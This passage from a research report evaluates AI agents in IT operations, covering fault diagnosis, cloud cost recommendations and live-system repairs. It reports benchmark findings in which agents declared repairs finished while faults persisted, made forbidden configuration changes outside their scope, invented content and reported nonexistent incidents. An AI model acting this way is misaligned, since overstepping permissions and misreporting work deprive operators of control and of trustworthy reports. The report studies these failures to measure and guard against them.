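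When Lu and colleagues replaced a Qwen model with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same agent, the share of incidents for which it named the right service rose from 79.2% to 90.0%, but the map score for correct runs rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. Companies that wait for better models to solve the grounding problem may therefore wait longer than the accuracy figures suggest, although one change of model is weak evidence for a general rule.

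### How investigations go wrong

IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, used MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy) to examine failed investigations. MAST lists 14 types of failure, drawn from more than 1,600 agent runs. It covers failures in an agent's design (such as not recognising when to stop), in its communication with people, tools and other agents, and in its checks on its own results. Sebin and colleagues applied it to 310 runs on ITBench's SRE scenarios.

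| | Gemini-3-Flash | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Average recall | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure types per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Action didn't match the stated reasoning | 31% | 92% of failed runs | 94% |
| Agent lost track of earlier conversation | 0% | 7% | 24% |

Gemini-3-Flash usually failed because of one or two isolated errors. Typically, it found the right signals but finished without checking them properly. Kimi-K2 often worked out a sensible next step but then ran a different command, and it had trouble recognising when the task was complete. In about a quarter of its failed runs, it strayed from the task, for example by debugging its own scripts after a minor tool error. GPT-OSS-120B sometimes forgot the alerts it was supposed to investigate.

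Repetition was mostly harmless. It appeared in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs, and engineers also recheck the same metric to see whether a system is stabilizing.

The article is inconsistent about the most important failure type, incorrect verification, in which an agent accepts its own answer after a poor check. Sebin and colleagues call it the strongest predictor of failure in all three models, but their summary lists it among the failures from which an agent can recover. Both descriptions could be partly right, because an agent that accepts its answer too easily will sometimes reach a correct diagnosis without grounding. The researchers' remedy is to let a run end only when a tool has returned hard evidence, instead of leaving that decision to the model.

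MAST describes how agents behave in general, while Lu and colleagues looked for errors specific to fault diagnosis in 154 failed runs, 50 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 104 with Qwen. Sonnet's most common error, in 86% of its failed runs, was misreading which side of a call between two services was at fault. Qwen's was blaming one service for another's problem without testing the connection between them, which happened in 68% of its failed runs and 54% of Sonnet's. In about half of its failed runs, Qwen never compared the system with its normal state before the incident. Agents also took missing data as a sign of health, in 30% of Sonnet's failed runs and 44% of Qwen's. A crashed program writes no error messages, so its log can look better than that of a program that is still running but logging errors.

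These errors are specific enough to guard against. The same team built a prototype that adds one safeguard for gathering evidence and another for verifying the diagnosis. The prototype raised the share of correct diagnoses by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the agent, the model and the test.

### Is a right answer enough?

The view that an agent only needs to name the right cause of an outage depends on several assumptions. An operations manager might hold this view because the team can fix the outage once it knows the cause, and might see missing evidence as a problem for auditors.

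Researchers know whether a diagnosis is right because they caused the fault, but the team in a real outage has only the agent's report. With evidence, the team can tell a good report from a bad one, and the figures Wang and colleagues published can be used to calculate how much it helps.

| Model and system | Correct when evidence was complete | Correct when evidence was incomplete |
|---|---|---|
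| GPT-5, OnlineBoutique | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-5, TrainTicket | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B, OnlineBoutique | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B, TrainTicket | 54% | 6% |

GPT-5's diagnosis was almost always right when it had complete evidence, and right about half the time when it didn't. Some of this difference must come from easy faults, where agents easily find both the evidence and the answer. The researchers also knew the true cause when they decided what counted as complete evidence. A company wouldn't know it, so it would have to start from the cause the agent claims and check whether the agent had made the observations needed to support it. For example, if the agent claims a label mismatch, a reviewer could ask to see both labels. Qwen3-14B's weaker results show that complete evidence doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion.

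The argument also assumes that identifying the right cause leads to the right repair. In the payment incident, restarting the service would speed it up for a while but leave the fault in place, while returning to the previous release would remove the fault. An agent that names only the payment service gives the team no basis for choosing between the two. Even a correct fault type can be too vague. The agent that found the wrong database port identified 34001 as incorrect but hadn't looked up the correct port.

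If every service slowed down minutes after a release and the team can safely return to the old version, it makes sense to do that first and look for the mechanism later, because waiting for proof would prolong the outage. Missing evidence matters more when a repair is expensive or hard to undo, or when the choice of repair depends on the missing fact.

A correct diagnosis also doesn't show that an agent will be right next time. An agent that sees slow responses and guesses "delay in the code" will be wrong when a slow network causes the same symptom. Coding agents have the same problem. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a finding that, depending on the model, between 0.5% and 23.2% of the coding-agent runs that passed their tests had reached the fix by a chaotic or unverified route. A company that measures only correct answers would count all of these runs as successes and might give the agent harder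 work as a result.

### When the correct result is no diagnosis

Finally, the manager's argument assumes that there is a fault to find and that the data is sufficient to find it. Alerts can be false, and people ask agents whether a system is healthy when nothing is wrong. In these cases, the agent should report no fault. If there is a fault but the evidence fits several causes, the agent should *abstain*, meaning decline to name a cause.

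There is little evidence on how agents behave when a system is healthy. Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, ran four agents on a demonstration application with 24 services, with and without an injected fault. Some agents reported incidents that didn't exist. They also did more work when nothing was wrong. Claude Code used on average 7.2 times as many tokens on questions about the healthy system as on questions about the faulty one. An agent can stop once it finds a fault, but when there is no fault it can always keep looking. The study comes from a company that sells a product to fix this problem, and it has only 72 runs, divided among four agents, two scenarios and two conditions (with and without the product). The direction of the result is plausible, but the exact ratios deserve little weight.

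A fault can also leave too little evidence for a model to identify its cause reliably. In the hardest TrainTicket faults in Cloud-OpsBench, such as network delays, the programs appeared healthy and nothing pointed directly to the cause. GPT-5's accuracy on these faults was 0.00, and the best of the eleven models reached 0.29. An answer of "cause unknown" would have been more useful to a team relying on GPT-5 than nearly every diagnosis the model gave for them.

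Current benchmarks give agents no reason to abstain. Wang and colleagues count a missing answer as incorrect, and in ITBench-AA an agent that names no component scores zero, the same as for a wrong answer. So even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting uncertainty.

In practice, a wrong diagnosis wastes the team's time. Suppose a correct one saves b minutes, a wrong one wastes c minutes, and abstaining does neither. If the agent has a probability p of being right, naming a cause is worthwhile when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, or equivalently when p is greater than c / (b + c). If a correct diagnosis saves 30 minutes and a wrong one wastes 90, the agent should name a cause only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, so the threshold there is zero.

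To apply such a threshold, an agent needs confidence figures that separate its good diagnoses from its bad ones. Rabanser and colleagues call this property discrimination and found it hard to improve. A company can use missing evidence as a cruder signal, by having the software around the agent hold back a diagnosis if the agent hasn't made the observations that its claimed cause requires. With GPT-5 on OnlineBoutique, a rule based on the researchers' own requirements would have held back most of the wrong diagnoses, but also about half of the correct ones.

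An agent that abstains can still save the team time if it hands over its work in a usable form. Zhao and colleagues recommend a record that separates observed facts (with their source and time), inferences (with their uncertainty) and proposed checks that would decide between competing explanations. For the payment incident, the agent might record that memory began to rise at 9:10 and traffic at 9:25, infer that the latest release is therefore a more likely cause than a surge in demand, and propose a comparison with the previous release to decide between the two.

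The same format would suit a cost alert, such as the one for the database whose daily cost jumped from $200 to $900. If the agent has no data on whether the increase came from new customers or from a program stuck in a loop, it should leave the cause open and name the person who could find out. It is unknown how often agents do this, because the tests of grounding described here use technical faults, and Artificial Analysis and IBM have only announced that they will extend ITBench-AA to financial operations.

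## Cost recommendations: whether a proposed saving is real

A saving is the difference between what a company spent and what it would have spent if it had changed nothing. No bill shows the second figure, so a company can follow an agent's advice and see its bill fall without knowing whether the advice saved any money. Researchers who break a test system on purpose don't have this problem, because they know what they broke.

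### Real, estimated and reported savings

A *real saving* is what a company would have spent without the change minus what it did spend, provided service levels did not fall. An *estimated saving* is a forecast made before the change, such as the "$140 a month" shown next to a recommendation. A *reported saving* is what a team claims afterwards, often by adding up the estimates or comparing bills from before and after the change.

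Suppose the web shop's servers cost $10,000 in September. The shop resizes some of them on 1 October and pays $9,600 for October, so comparing the two bills gives a saving of $400. But orders rose by 20% in October. If costs follow orders, the servers would have cost $12,000 without the resizing, so the real saving is $2,400. If orders had instead fallen by 20% and the bill had been $7,500, the team would have reported a saving of $2,500. But the servers would have cost about $8,000 without the resizing, so the real saving would have been $500.

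The condition about service levels excludes cuts that make the service worse for customers. If a company moves to a smaller server and it fails, the cloud bill still goes down, but the lost orders appear in different accounts. The cost of making the change, including engineers' time and the fees for running the agent, also counts against the saving. Morley argues that FinOps teams must start considering measures such as "cost per thought" as agents take on more complex reasoning.

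A company can estimate what it would have spent without the change by multiplying its old cost per order by the new number of orders. It can also leave some servers unchanged for comparison. If an agent recommends shrinking 100 similar servers, the company could shrink a random 50 and compare the two groups after a month. This delays half of the savings, but it doesn't depend on costs being proportional to orders.

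### How AWS arrives at a recommendation

AWS's FinOps agent gets some of its rightsizing advice from AWS Compute Optimizer. By default, this service reads each resource's specifications and its last 14 days of usage, according to the AWS documentation. For rented servers, it takes the highest usage in each five-minute interval, so short spikes aren't averaged away. It then lists up to three alternatives for a server, ranked by estimated savings, performance risk and the effort of moving, according to the AWS Compute Blog. Other providers have their own rules, so the thresholds and time windows given here apply only to AWS.

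A savings estimate is only as accurate as the prices and usage data behind it. It can also be wrong because the bill and telemetry both leave out a relevant fact, such as why a company keeps a particular server.

### Errors that start in the bill

**Late or amended bills.** Providers can add to or correct a month's billing data after the month has ended. On 2 December, an agent might compare November's $83,000 with October's $90,000 and report a saving of $7,000. If late usage records then add $5,000 to November's bill, the saving shrinks to $2,000. An amendment can also create a false saving. If the provider credits the company $3,000 for an outage, the bill falls, but not because of any recommendation.

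**List prices and discounted prices.** Suppose a server has a list price of $280 a month, and one half its size has a list price of $140. An agent working from list prices would estimate that switching to the smaller server saves $140 a month. If the company has negotiated 30% off everything, its bill would fall from $196 to $98, a saving of $98. If the company pays for the larger server through a commitment that it can't apply to anything else, it would save nothing until the term ends.

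Whether an AWS estimate reflects such discounts depends on its source. Compute Optimizer accounts for existing commitments if the customer has enabled another service, Cost Optimization Hub. According to the AWS FAQ, Cost Explorer selects the recommendations that may save money and combines them with the customer's billing data, credits and commitments. The Compute Optimizer console lists every recommendation, regardless of its effect on cost. An agent that quotes an estimate should therefore state which prices the estimate uses.

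**Missing tags.** A tag is a label, such as "team: checkout", that a customer attaches to a resource to trace its cost. Suppose the checkout team replaces a tagged server that costs $2,000 a month with an identical one and forgets the tag. An agent that adds up the team's tagged costs will find a saving of $2,000 a month, but the company's total bill will stay the same.

Some practitioners told Morley they are exploring agents that infer an untagged resource's purpose from when it runs and which services it connects to. That could help, but the result is a guess. A wrong guess moves the cost to the wrong team, creating a false saving in one report and a false increase in another.

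### Errors that start in the usage data

**Missing memory metrics.** A database server with 16 processors and 128 GB of memory might use a quarter of its processor capacity and 100 GB of its memory. Based on processor use alone, the server could be half the size, but it would then have only 64 GB of memory, and the database would slow down badly or crash.

Compute Optimizer analyzes processor, network and local storage use by default, according to AWS's *Amazon Compute Optimizer FAQs*. It also considers memory once the customer supplies the data through AWS's CloudWatch agent or another monitoring product, as AWS (2024) explained when it made this part of the service adjustable. A tool without memory data can ignore memory and risk recommending a server that is too small, or keep the amount of memory unchanged and risk missing real savings. In fault diagnosis, agents often took missing data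 as a sign of health, and an agent that made the same mistake with memory would present a recommendation that ignores memory as safe.

**A short look-back window can miss a monthly peak.** Suppose the web shop closes its accounts on the 30th of each month, and the server that does this needs seven of its eight processors that day and two on every other day. On the 20th, a tool that uses the last 14 days of data would rate the server as three-quarters idle and recommend four processors. On the 5th, the data would include the peak, and the tool would recommend no change. In a 30-day month, the window misses the peak on 16 days, so a check on a random day gives the wrong advice more than half the time.

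AWS has acknowledged that recommendations based on 14 days of data "weren't relevant" for workloads with monthly or quarterly patterns. It now offers a free 32-day window and a 93-day window that costs about $0.25 per server per month, according to its Cloud Financial Management blog. In June, AWS (2026) extended the 32-day option to disk volumes and containerized services, and named month-end processing as a reason to use it. The default is still 14 days.

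For 200 servers, the longest window would cost about $50 a month, less than the estimated saving from shrinking one of them. But it covers only a quarter of the year, so most of the time it would miss a shop's Black Friday peak. A long window can also hide a real saving, because it may include old peaks from a demanding program that moved to another server two months ago.

### Growth and standby capacity

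Even complete data can mislead an agent that doesn't know why the company is spending the money. *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes two incidents that both begin with an alert that an application costs 20% more than expected. In both, an autoscaler, a program that adds copies of an application when demand rises, has started more copies than usual.

In one incident, the extra copies serve a lasting rise in traffic. The application is healthy and the budget has room, so the company should raise the alert threshold. In the other incident, traffic has also risen, but the copies are mostly idle because the autoscaler adds new ones too early, so the company should correct the autoscaler's settings and delete the surplus. An agent has to check how busy the copies are to tell which incident it is handling.

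In a run that Jha and colleagues published, the agent skipped this check. It read the cost alert, counted the copies of each part of the application and saw that the advertising service had many. It then recommended running fewer, although the application was under heavy load. Following this advice would have lowered the bill, and a before-and-after comparison would have shown the difference as a saving.

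Standby capacity can look like waste because it is supposed to do nothing until it is needed. AWS classes a server as idle if, over 14 days, its processor use never reaches 5% and its network traffic stays below 5 MB a day. A forgotten test server would meet these criteria, but so could a standby server with all its software installed, ready to take over if the main one fails.

Suppose the emergency server costs $300 a month, or $3,600 a year. Without it, a failure of the main server would cost the shop $100,000, and the main server fails about once in 20 years. The expected loss from deleting the emergency server is then $5,000 a year, which is more than it costs to keep. But in 19 years out of 20, the deletion would look like a success. The usage data doesn't distinguish the two servers, so the agent needs a tag or a file from the customer.

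### Why two savings may not add up

Two estimates can each be correct and still give a wrong total, because each assumes that nothing else changes. Suppose a company uses servers worth $100 an hour at list prices, around the clock. An agent has two recommendations:

- **Rightsizing** would cut usage to $60 an hour, which saves $40.
- **A commitment** covering $80 of usage at 30% off would cost $56 an hour. With the remaining $20 at list price, the company would pay $76, which saves $24.

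The agent adds $40 and $24 and forecasts a saving of $64 an hour. But the company has to pay $56 for the commitment even if it doesn't use all of it. After rightsizing, it uses only $60 worth of servers, all covered by the commitment, so it pays $56 and saves $44.

| What the company does | Hourly cost | Hourly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 | – |
| Rightsizing only | $60 | $40 |
| $80 commitment only | $76 | $24 |
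| Both, as the agent forecasts | $36 | $64 |
| Both, in reality | $56 | $44 |
| Rightsizing, then a $60 commitment | $42 | $58 |

In the last row, the company first reduces its usage, then commits to the $60 that remains, and pays $42 an hour. That is $14 less than the $56 it would pay with the larger commitment, or $122,640 less over a year of 8,760 hours.

If U is the company's hourly usage at list prices and C is the hourly usage covered by the commitment, also at list prices, the hourly cost is 0.7 × C, plus U − C if usage exceeds the commitment. An $80 commitment costs $56 an hour, so it saves money only while usage stays above $56. If rightsizing had cut usage to $50, the company would have paid $6 an hour more with the commitment than at list prices.

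Rightsizing first takes time, and the company pays full price until it commits to anything, but it can avoid most of this loss by committing at once to the $60 that it expects to need. Until the resizing is done, it would pay $82 an hour, against $76 with the larger commitment, and this $6 difference would continue if the resizing never happened. If the resizing happens soon, the smaller commitment costs $14 an hour less than the larger one. If we ignore the short wait and assume that the company can't cancel either commitment, the smaller one has the lower expected cost when the chance of the resizing going ahead is above 30%.

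Usage also varies from hour to hour. Suppose that after rightsizing the company uses $40 worth of servers in half the hours and $80 in the other half. Average usage is still $60. But if unused commitment doesn't carry over from one hour to the next, the average hourly cost is $52 with a $60 commitment and $48 with a $40 commitment. An agent that sizes a commitment to average usage would therefore recommend too large a commitment.

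A company's measure of success can hide all this. Jha and colleagues list the effective savings rate among common FinOps measures and define it as spending after discounts divided by the cost of the same usage at on-demand prices. Subtracting the result from 100% gives the saving. With the $80 commitment and no rightsizing, the company saves 24% by this measure. After rightsizing, it pays $56 for $60 worth of usage, and the saving by this measure drops to about 7%, even though the hourly bill has fallen by $20. A team with a target for this rate would have a reason not to shrink its servers.

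IBM's FinOps agent could easily make the addition error. In Vo and colleagues' published data model, a rightsizing recommendation has a field called `estimatedSavings`, a commitment recommendation has one called `potentialSavings`, and nothing connects the two. The system removes duplicate records, but a resize and a commitment aren't duplicates. GPT-4o's plan collects both kinds of recommendation and then investigates each one, but it has no step for working out their combined effect. Rightsizing advice can also come from both Turbonomic and Apptio, so the agent might count the same resize twice if the system fails to match the two records.

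AWS's estimates account for existing commitments, which addresses a related problem but doesn't help with a commitment the customer is still considering. In both cases, ordinary software can solve the problem by calculating the bill for the whole set of proposed changes, using the formula above and the company's own prices, so that a language model doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself.

### What FOCUS fixes and what it leaves

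The FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification (FOCUS) is an open standard for billing data. The FinOps Foundation's *FOCUS Specification* sets common column names and minimum requirements so that a company can combine bills from several providers without writing its own translation rules.

The standard separates prices that an agent might otherwise confuse. *Version History*, a set of third-party notes on FOCUS, names four cost columns that have been part of it since version 1.0 in 2024. Suppose the server with a list price of $280 a month costs $252 under a negotiated contract and $196 with a commitment, which the company paid for a year in advance. In a later month, the server's row would contain:

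| Column | Amount | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `ListCost` | $280 | The public price |
| `ContractedCost` | $252 | The price after negotiated discounts |
| `EffectiveCost` | $196 | The price after all discounts, with advance payments spread over the term |
| `BilledCost` | $0 | What the provider charges on the invoice for this usage |

In the month of the advance payment, the company's billed cost includes $2,352 for the whole year. An agent that compares billed costs would find a large drop the following month and might report it as a saving. The effective cost column is usually better for judging savings, and the billed cost column for checking invoices.

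Later versions address other gaps. FinOps Foundation's *Introducing FOCUS™ 1.2* (2025) describes a new column that links each row to an invoice. Version 1.3 lets providers indicate how complete and recent their data is, according to APMdigest's *FinOps Foundation Launches FOCUS 1.3*. This version also shows how providers split the cost of shared containers and databases, and adds a dataset for contract commitments. An agent could use the completeness information to delay its November report until the late records arrive.

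Version 1.4, which the standard's steering committee approved on 4 June 2026, adds datasets for invoice details and billing periods. The FinOps Foundation's reason is that usage data shows what a company used but not what is on its invoice, so practitioners can't always catch invoice errors before they pay. The Foundation has left price sheets to version 1.5. Until then, an agent can look up what the company pays for its current servers in the usage data, but it may need another source for the price of a server size the company has never rented.

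Providers also take time to adopt each version. Nhem reports that at the June conference where the FinOps Foundation announced version 1.4, Google Cloud presented its support for 1.2 and Oracle presented its support for 1.3. A company that uses both may therefore have a completeness signal for only one of the two bills.

Better billing data doesn't fix several of the errors above. FOCUS data can include only the tags that someone applied. It doesn't show memory use, which servers are for emergencies, or whether the company wants the growth it is paying for. It also records only what happened, so someone still has to estimate what would have happened without the change.

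### Tests of agents on cost work

There is very little evidence on whether agents give sound cost advice. None of the 2025 and 2026 tests found for this report compares an agent's proposed savings with a company's later bills. Artificial Analysis uses its version of ITBench to test fault diagnosis, and Vo and colleagues counted valid tickets on mock data.

The original ITBench includes cost tasks, but its results differ between two versions of the paper. The February 2025 version has 94 scenarios, only two of which concern FinOps, one easy and one hard. GPT-4o identified the cause of the cost alert in 33% of attempts and Llama 3.3 70B in 16.6%, while two smaller models never did. No model resolved either scenario, so the abstract gives a score of 0%.

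Jha and colleagues also measured how close each agent came to the best possible cost. The score is 1 minus the gap between the actual and optimal values, expressed as a fraction of the optimal value. All four models scored between 0.47 and 0.49 for processor cost, including the two that never found the cause, so a correct diagnosis made almost no difference to the cost score. The measure also treats overspending and underspending alike. A score of 0.5 could mean that the company pays 50% too much or that it spends only half of what the application needs, and the second error is likely to be worse for customers.

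These scenarios use made-up prices for processors and memory and almost nothing for networks. They include no discounts, purchase commitments or late invoices, so even an agent with a perfect score would be untested on most of the errors described above. The paper lists 14 FinOps measures, including forecast accuracy and the share of commitments wasted, but the scenarios use only an alert about a change in spending.

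The version of *ITBench* that Jha and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025 has 102 scenarios. According to the conference slides, 42 are for SRE and 50 for security and compliance, which leaves ten for FinOps. Agents resolved 25.8% of the FinOps scenarios, excluding those on anomaly detection, where they reached an F1 score of 0.35. F1 combines the share of real anomalies that an agent finds with the share of its alerts that are right, so an agent with 35% on both would score 0.35. The rise from 0% to 25.8% doesn't show that agents improved, because the scenarios also changed. Newer models than those in the February version would probably do better, but nobody seems to have published their scores on these tasks.

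Another IBM agent scored higher on a narrower task. *Agentic Solutions for IT Financial Operations* (Turkkan, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested it on six ITBench scenarios that involve answering questions from a sample of FOCUS billing data. An answer counted only if it matched the correct values, and the team ran each scenario ten times with each of four language models.

Their first agent wrote its own database queries, but it often chose the wrong columns and invented content to complete the task. Better instructions helped only the Llama models whose errors the team had studied. A specialised tool for turning questions into queries improved results with every model. The largest gains came when the agent also split hard questions into simple queries and left the calculations to a Python program. Accuracy with this design was up to 90%, or above 90% according to the paper's closing section.

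This is evidence that an agent can read a bill, and that tools for exact work matter as much as the model. But unlike a question such as "How much did we spend on storage?", "How much would we save?" has no answer in the data. Some of the remaining failures came from wrong column names or values. These errors are harder to notice than a crash, because a query that uses list cost instead of effective cost still returns a plausible amount.

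*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build harder cost tasks with known answers. The method first generates a complete, correct version of a task's data, which stays hidden from the agent. It then produces the files the agent sees and damages them in planned ways, for example by removing or duplicating records. In one example, an AWS cost-optimisation task, the agent must also read a screenshot of a billing dashboard. Because the correct answer is known in advance, a program can check the agent's result exactly. The same approach could test an agent on duplicate savings or a missing month-end peak. However, Hu and colleagues built their tasks mainly to train models, and they highlight results in computing and mathematics, not cost decisions.

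## Changes to running systems: from a correct diagnosis to a safe repair

A wrong savings estimate does no harm until someone acts on it. When an agent changes a running system, a mistake can reach customers within seconds, even if the agent's diagnosis was correct. Nearly all the evidence on such changes comes from repairs of technical faults. ITBench's few FinOps scenarios are the only tests involving cost in which agents change anything.

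### Four tests of a safe repair

A repair is *safe* if it passes four tests:

- **Recovery:** the service works again for its users under normal traffic.
- **Durability:** the change survives a restart, and the fault doesn't return when the conditions that triggered it do.
- **Scope:** the agent changes only what the repair requires and what it has permission to change, and it leaves other services and data intact.
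- **Stopping:** the agent continues until the service has recovered, and then makes no further changes.

Suppose payments at the web shop fail because the checkout program can open only ten database connections at a time. An agent raises the limit to 40, and payments go through again. If it changes the limit only in the running program, not in the configuration file, the next restart will bring back the limit of ten. If it also switches off the fraud check to reduce the load, it goes beyond its scope. It stops too early if it closes the ticket while 3,000 failed orders are still waiting in a queue, and too late if it keeps raising the limit until the database runs out of memory.

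The same tests apply to rightsizing, but the last one takes longer. An agent that halves a server's capacity on a Tuesday can measure normal response times within minutes, but it can't confirm that the smaller server is large enough until Friday evening's peak has passed.

### Choosing an action after a correct diagnosis

Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, tested the step from diagnosis to repair. They injected 302 faults of eight types into six services of a demonstration shop. For each fault, they gave a language model the logs, events, metrics and system state, and asked for a diagnosis and a repair plan. Each plan consisted of one of seven operations, a target and any details the operation needed, such as a new memory limit. A plan counted as valid only if it matched one on the researchers' list for that fault.

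The models came from the Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM families. They did best with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant material and adds it to the model's instructions. With RAG, they named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents, but only 36.8% to 60.3% of their plans were valid. Even when a model correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, 39.5% to 62.0% of its plans were invalid.

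Faults in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a service's name into its network address, show how this happens. If the shopping cart service can't look up another service's address, restarting it produces a fresh copy with the same broken lookup. The valid action is to repair the lookup. All five models scored zero on DNS faults, although they named the affected service at least 88% of the time. They did well on faults that a routine action fixes, such as a crashed program that needs a restart.

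DNS faults make up 96 of the 302 incidents, and excluding them raises the best model's share of valid plans from 60% to 88%. Plans for these faults often did not specify which lookup needed repair. Across all faults, about 30% of invalid plans proposed a plausible operation but lacked a required detail. An agent working on a live system might find that detail after an error message. But incomplete plans explain only part of the gap, because 68% of invalid plans chose the wrong operation.

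Qi and colleagues also tried a fixed table that assigns one action to each type of fault. Given the correct diagnosis every time, the table produced valid plans for 59.9% of incidents. The best model produced valid plans for 60.5% of the incidents it had diagnosed correctly, so it chose repairs for those incidents about as well as the table did.

Finally, the researchers injected the faults again and carried out the plans from one Qwen model. All 146 of its valid plans restored the service within 75 seconds. However, they counted a recovery only if the plan was on their list, so the replay doesn't show how many "invalid" plans would have worked.

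### How Incident-Arena grades a repair

In Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues let agents carry out the repairs themselves. Of the 20 tasks, 13 use a workplace chat system modelled on Slack, six use the business software ERPNext and one uses the online shop software Saleor. Each task contains one to three faults, such as a connection limit that is too low. A program sends user traffic to the system throughout. The agent has one hour and limited permissions, and can read metrics and logs.

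Two sets of hidden checks, called gates, then decide whether the repair passes:

- For the **outcome gate**, the testers measure how many requests succeed, how quickly, and with how many errors over three minutes of new traffic.
- For the **safety gate**, they restart the affected service or trigger the fault again. They then check that the change is still in place, that the agent altered only permitted settings and that protected data is intact.

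A trial passes only if it clears both gates. To check the tests, Fu and colleagues ran a scripted reference fix on every task, which always passed, and an agent that did nothing, which always failed.

Ten models, each running in a program for coding agents, attempted the 20 tasks three times at every available reasoning-effort setting, for a total of 3,000 trials. Averaged across settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of trials, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44%. Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 came last with 26% each. The order at the top is uncertain because there were only 20 tasks. The 95% interval runs from 43% to 74% for GPT-6 Astra and from 39% to 69% for Claude Opus 5.5.

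The best single configuration was GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort setting. Fu and colleagues give its score as 64.3% in one place, 65% in another and 60.0% in a chart, which shows 36 successes in 60 trials. The 64.3% figure may leave out four trials, since 36 successes in 56 trials would be 64.3%.

Across all models, 38% of trials passed both gates. The outcome gate alone would have passed 71% of trials if the results table lists that gate first, or 46% if it lists it second. The second order may be right, because the text describes more trials that failed only the outcome gate than the first order allows. Either way, a company that checks only whether the service is healthy again would accept hundreds of repairs that fail the safety gate.

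### The ways repairs failed

Fu and colleagues sorted the failed trials into classes. The counts overlap, because one trial can fail in several ways.

| What went wrong | Failed trials |
|---|---|
| An original fault, or the damage it had done, was still there | 809 |
| The repair didn't survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
| The agent declared success while the service was still outside its limits | 756 |
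| The agent changed a setting that the task didn't permit | 448 |
| The agent ran out of time or steps without declaring the repair finished | 317 |

These counts are approximate. The text gives 1,948 failures in total, but the results for the two gates add up to 1,861.

In most of the cases where the setting was recorded (261 of 439), the agent made a forbidden change to a part of the system other than the faulty one. In 57 cases, it changed the right setting but exceeded the allowed limit, and in 51 it changed protected settings of the database server.

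In 507 of the 809 trials in the first row, the agent left damage behind, such as duplicate or inconsistent records. Fixing the cause of a fault doesn't remove these records, just as raising the connection limit doesn't process the orders that failed earlier.

Agents also tended to stop after repairing one of several faults. On the twelve tasks with more than one fault, they applied only part of the reference fix in 595 trials. Of these trials, 15 passed, but the agents declared 549 complete. The first repair may have relieved the most visible symptom and made the system look healthy enough.

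Fu and colleagues assigned each failure to a single class, and the most common class differed by model. GPT-6 Astra most often ran out of time (32% of its failures), Claude Opus 5.5 most often declared success too early (32%), and GPT-5.6 Terra most often changed forbidden settings (30%). A company could limit forbidden changes with tighter permissions, but these would not help an agent that runs out of time.

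### Why the right fix was often not enough

Agents applied the whole reference fix in 1,638 trials, but 672 of those trials (41%) still failed.

In about half of these failures (340), the agent failed only the outcome gate. Sometimes it declared success while a queue was still draining or a service was still restarting. More often, it hadn't cleared earlier damage that kept the service outside its limits. In another 329 trials, the agent failed a safety check, often because it spoiled its own repair. In 145 trials it moved a maintenance job to another unsafe time, and in 38 it set a connection limit correctly and then raised it too far.

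Finding the repair took little time. Agents made their first correct change after a median of 3.3 minutes, out of the hour they had. What they did afterwards was closely related to whether they passed:

| After the whole fix was in place | Trials that passed |
|---|---|
| No further changes | 70% |
| Further changes | 53% |
| Agent declared success within 2 minutes | 72% |
| Agent declared success after 2 to 10 minutes | 60% |
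| Agent declared success after 10 minutes or more | 19% |

Differences in task difficulty don't explain this pattern. Fu and colleagues compared trials of the same task and found that those that finished quickly did better on eleven of the twelve tasks with enough data, by 20 percentage points on average.

Many agents stopped too early, yet those that finished quickly did better. These findings are compatible because the risk comes from making further adjustments, while waiting is harmless if the agent only watches the service, and it gives a queue time to drain. Trouble may also cause the delay, rather than result from it, because an agent that sees the service still performing badly has a reason to keep working. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents should verify a repair under load and then leave it alone. This is sensible, but they didn't test an agent that did so.

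A smaller experiment shows how an agent can wrongly conclude that it has finished. Researchers changed one task so that an outside program restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. The agent still reported the fault as resolved in 11 of 17 trials. In each of those 11 trials, it had tried a test write to the database that succeeded in the short gap before the fault came back. The software around an agent could guard against this by accepting a report of success only after the service has stayed healthy for several minutes.

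### Would more reasoning solve the problem?

Many of these failures look like carelessness that longer reasoning might prevent. Eight of the ten models had the same five effort settings, and Fu and colleagues ran 480 trials at each.

| Effort setting | Trials that passed | Average cost per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39.2% | $1.46 |
| Medium | 40.0% | $1.76 |
| High | 40.2% | $2.23 |
| Extra high | 41.9% | $2.63 |
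| Maximum | 43.8% | $3.38 |

From the lowest setting to the highest, the pass rate rose by 4.6 points and the cost by a factor of 2.3. The gain may not be real, because the range of uncertainty runs from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 13.8. This is a stronger objection to the highest setting than its cost. If the gain is real, the extra $1.92 per trial comes to about $42 for each additional successful repair, which is far less than most companies lose in an outage.

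Some results suggest that more effort helps in certain cases. The pass rate rose by 9.7 points on tasks with several faults but fell by 3.1 on tasks with a single fault. Fu and colleagues give this little weight because results conflicted across the three applications. Muse Spark 1.3, which has six settings, reportedly improved from 23% to 42%, but a chart in the same work shows 25% at its highest setting.

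The one-hour limit may also hide part of the benefit, since a model that reasons for longer has less time to act. But real outages are urgent too, so a company can't simply remove the limit.

Using a newer model helped much more than raising the effort setting. Claude Opus 5 passed 36% of trials at an average cost of $2.30, and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 54% at $2.00. These failures may well become rarer as models improve, but for a company already using a current model, the highest effort setting alone is unlikely to prevent them.

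### Vague instructions and changes outside the scope

An agent can stay within its scope only if it can tell which changes are allowed. The agents in Incident-Arena received brief instructions and had to judge which changes a repair required, so some of the forbidden changes they made may have been reasonable guesses.

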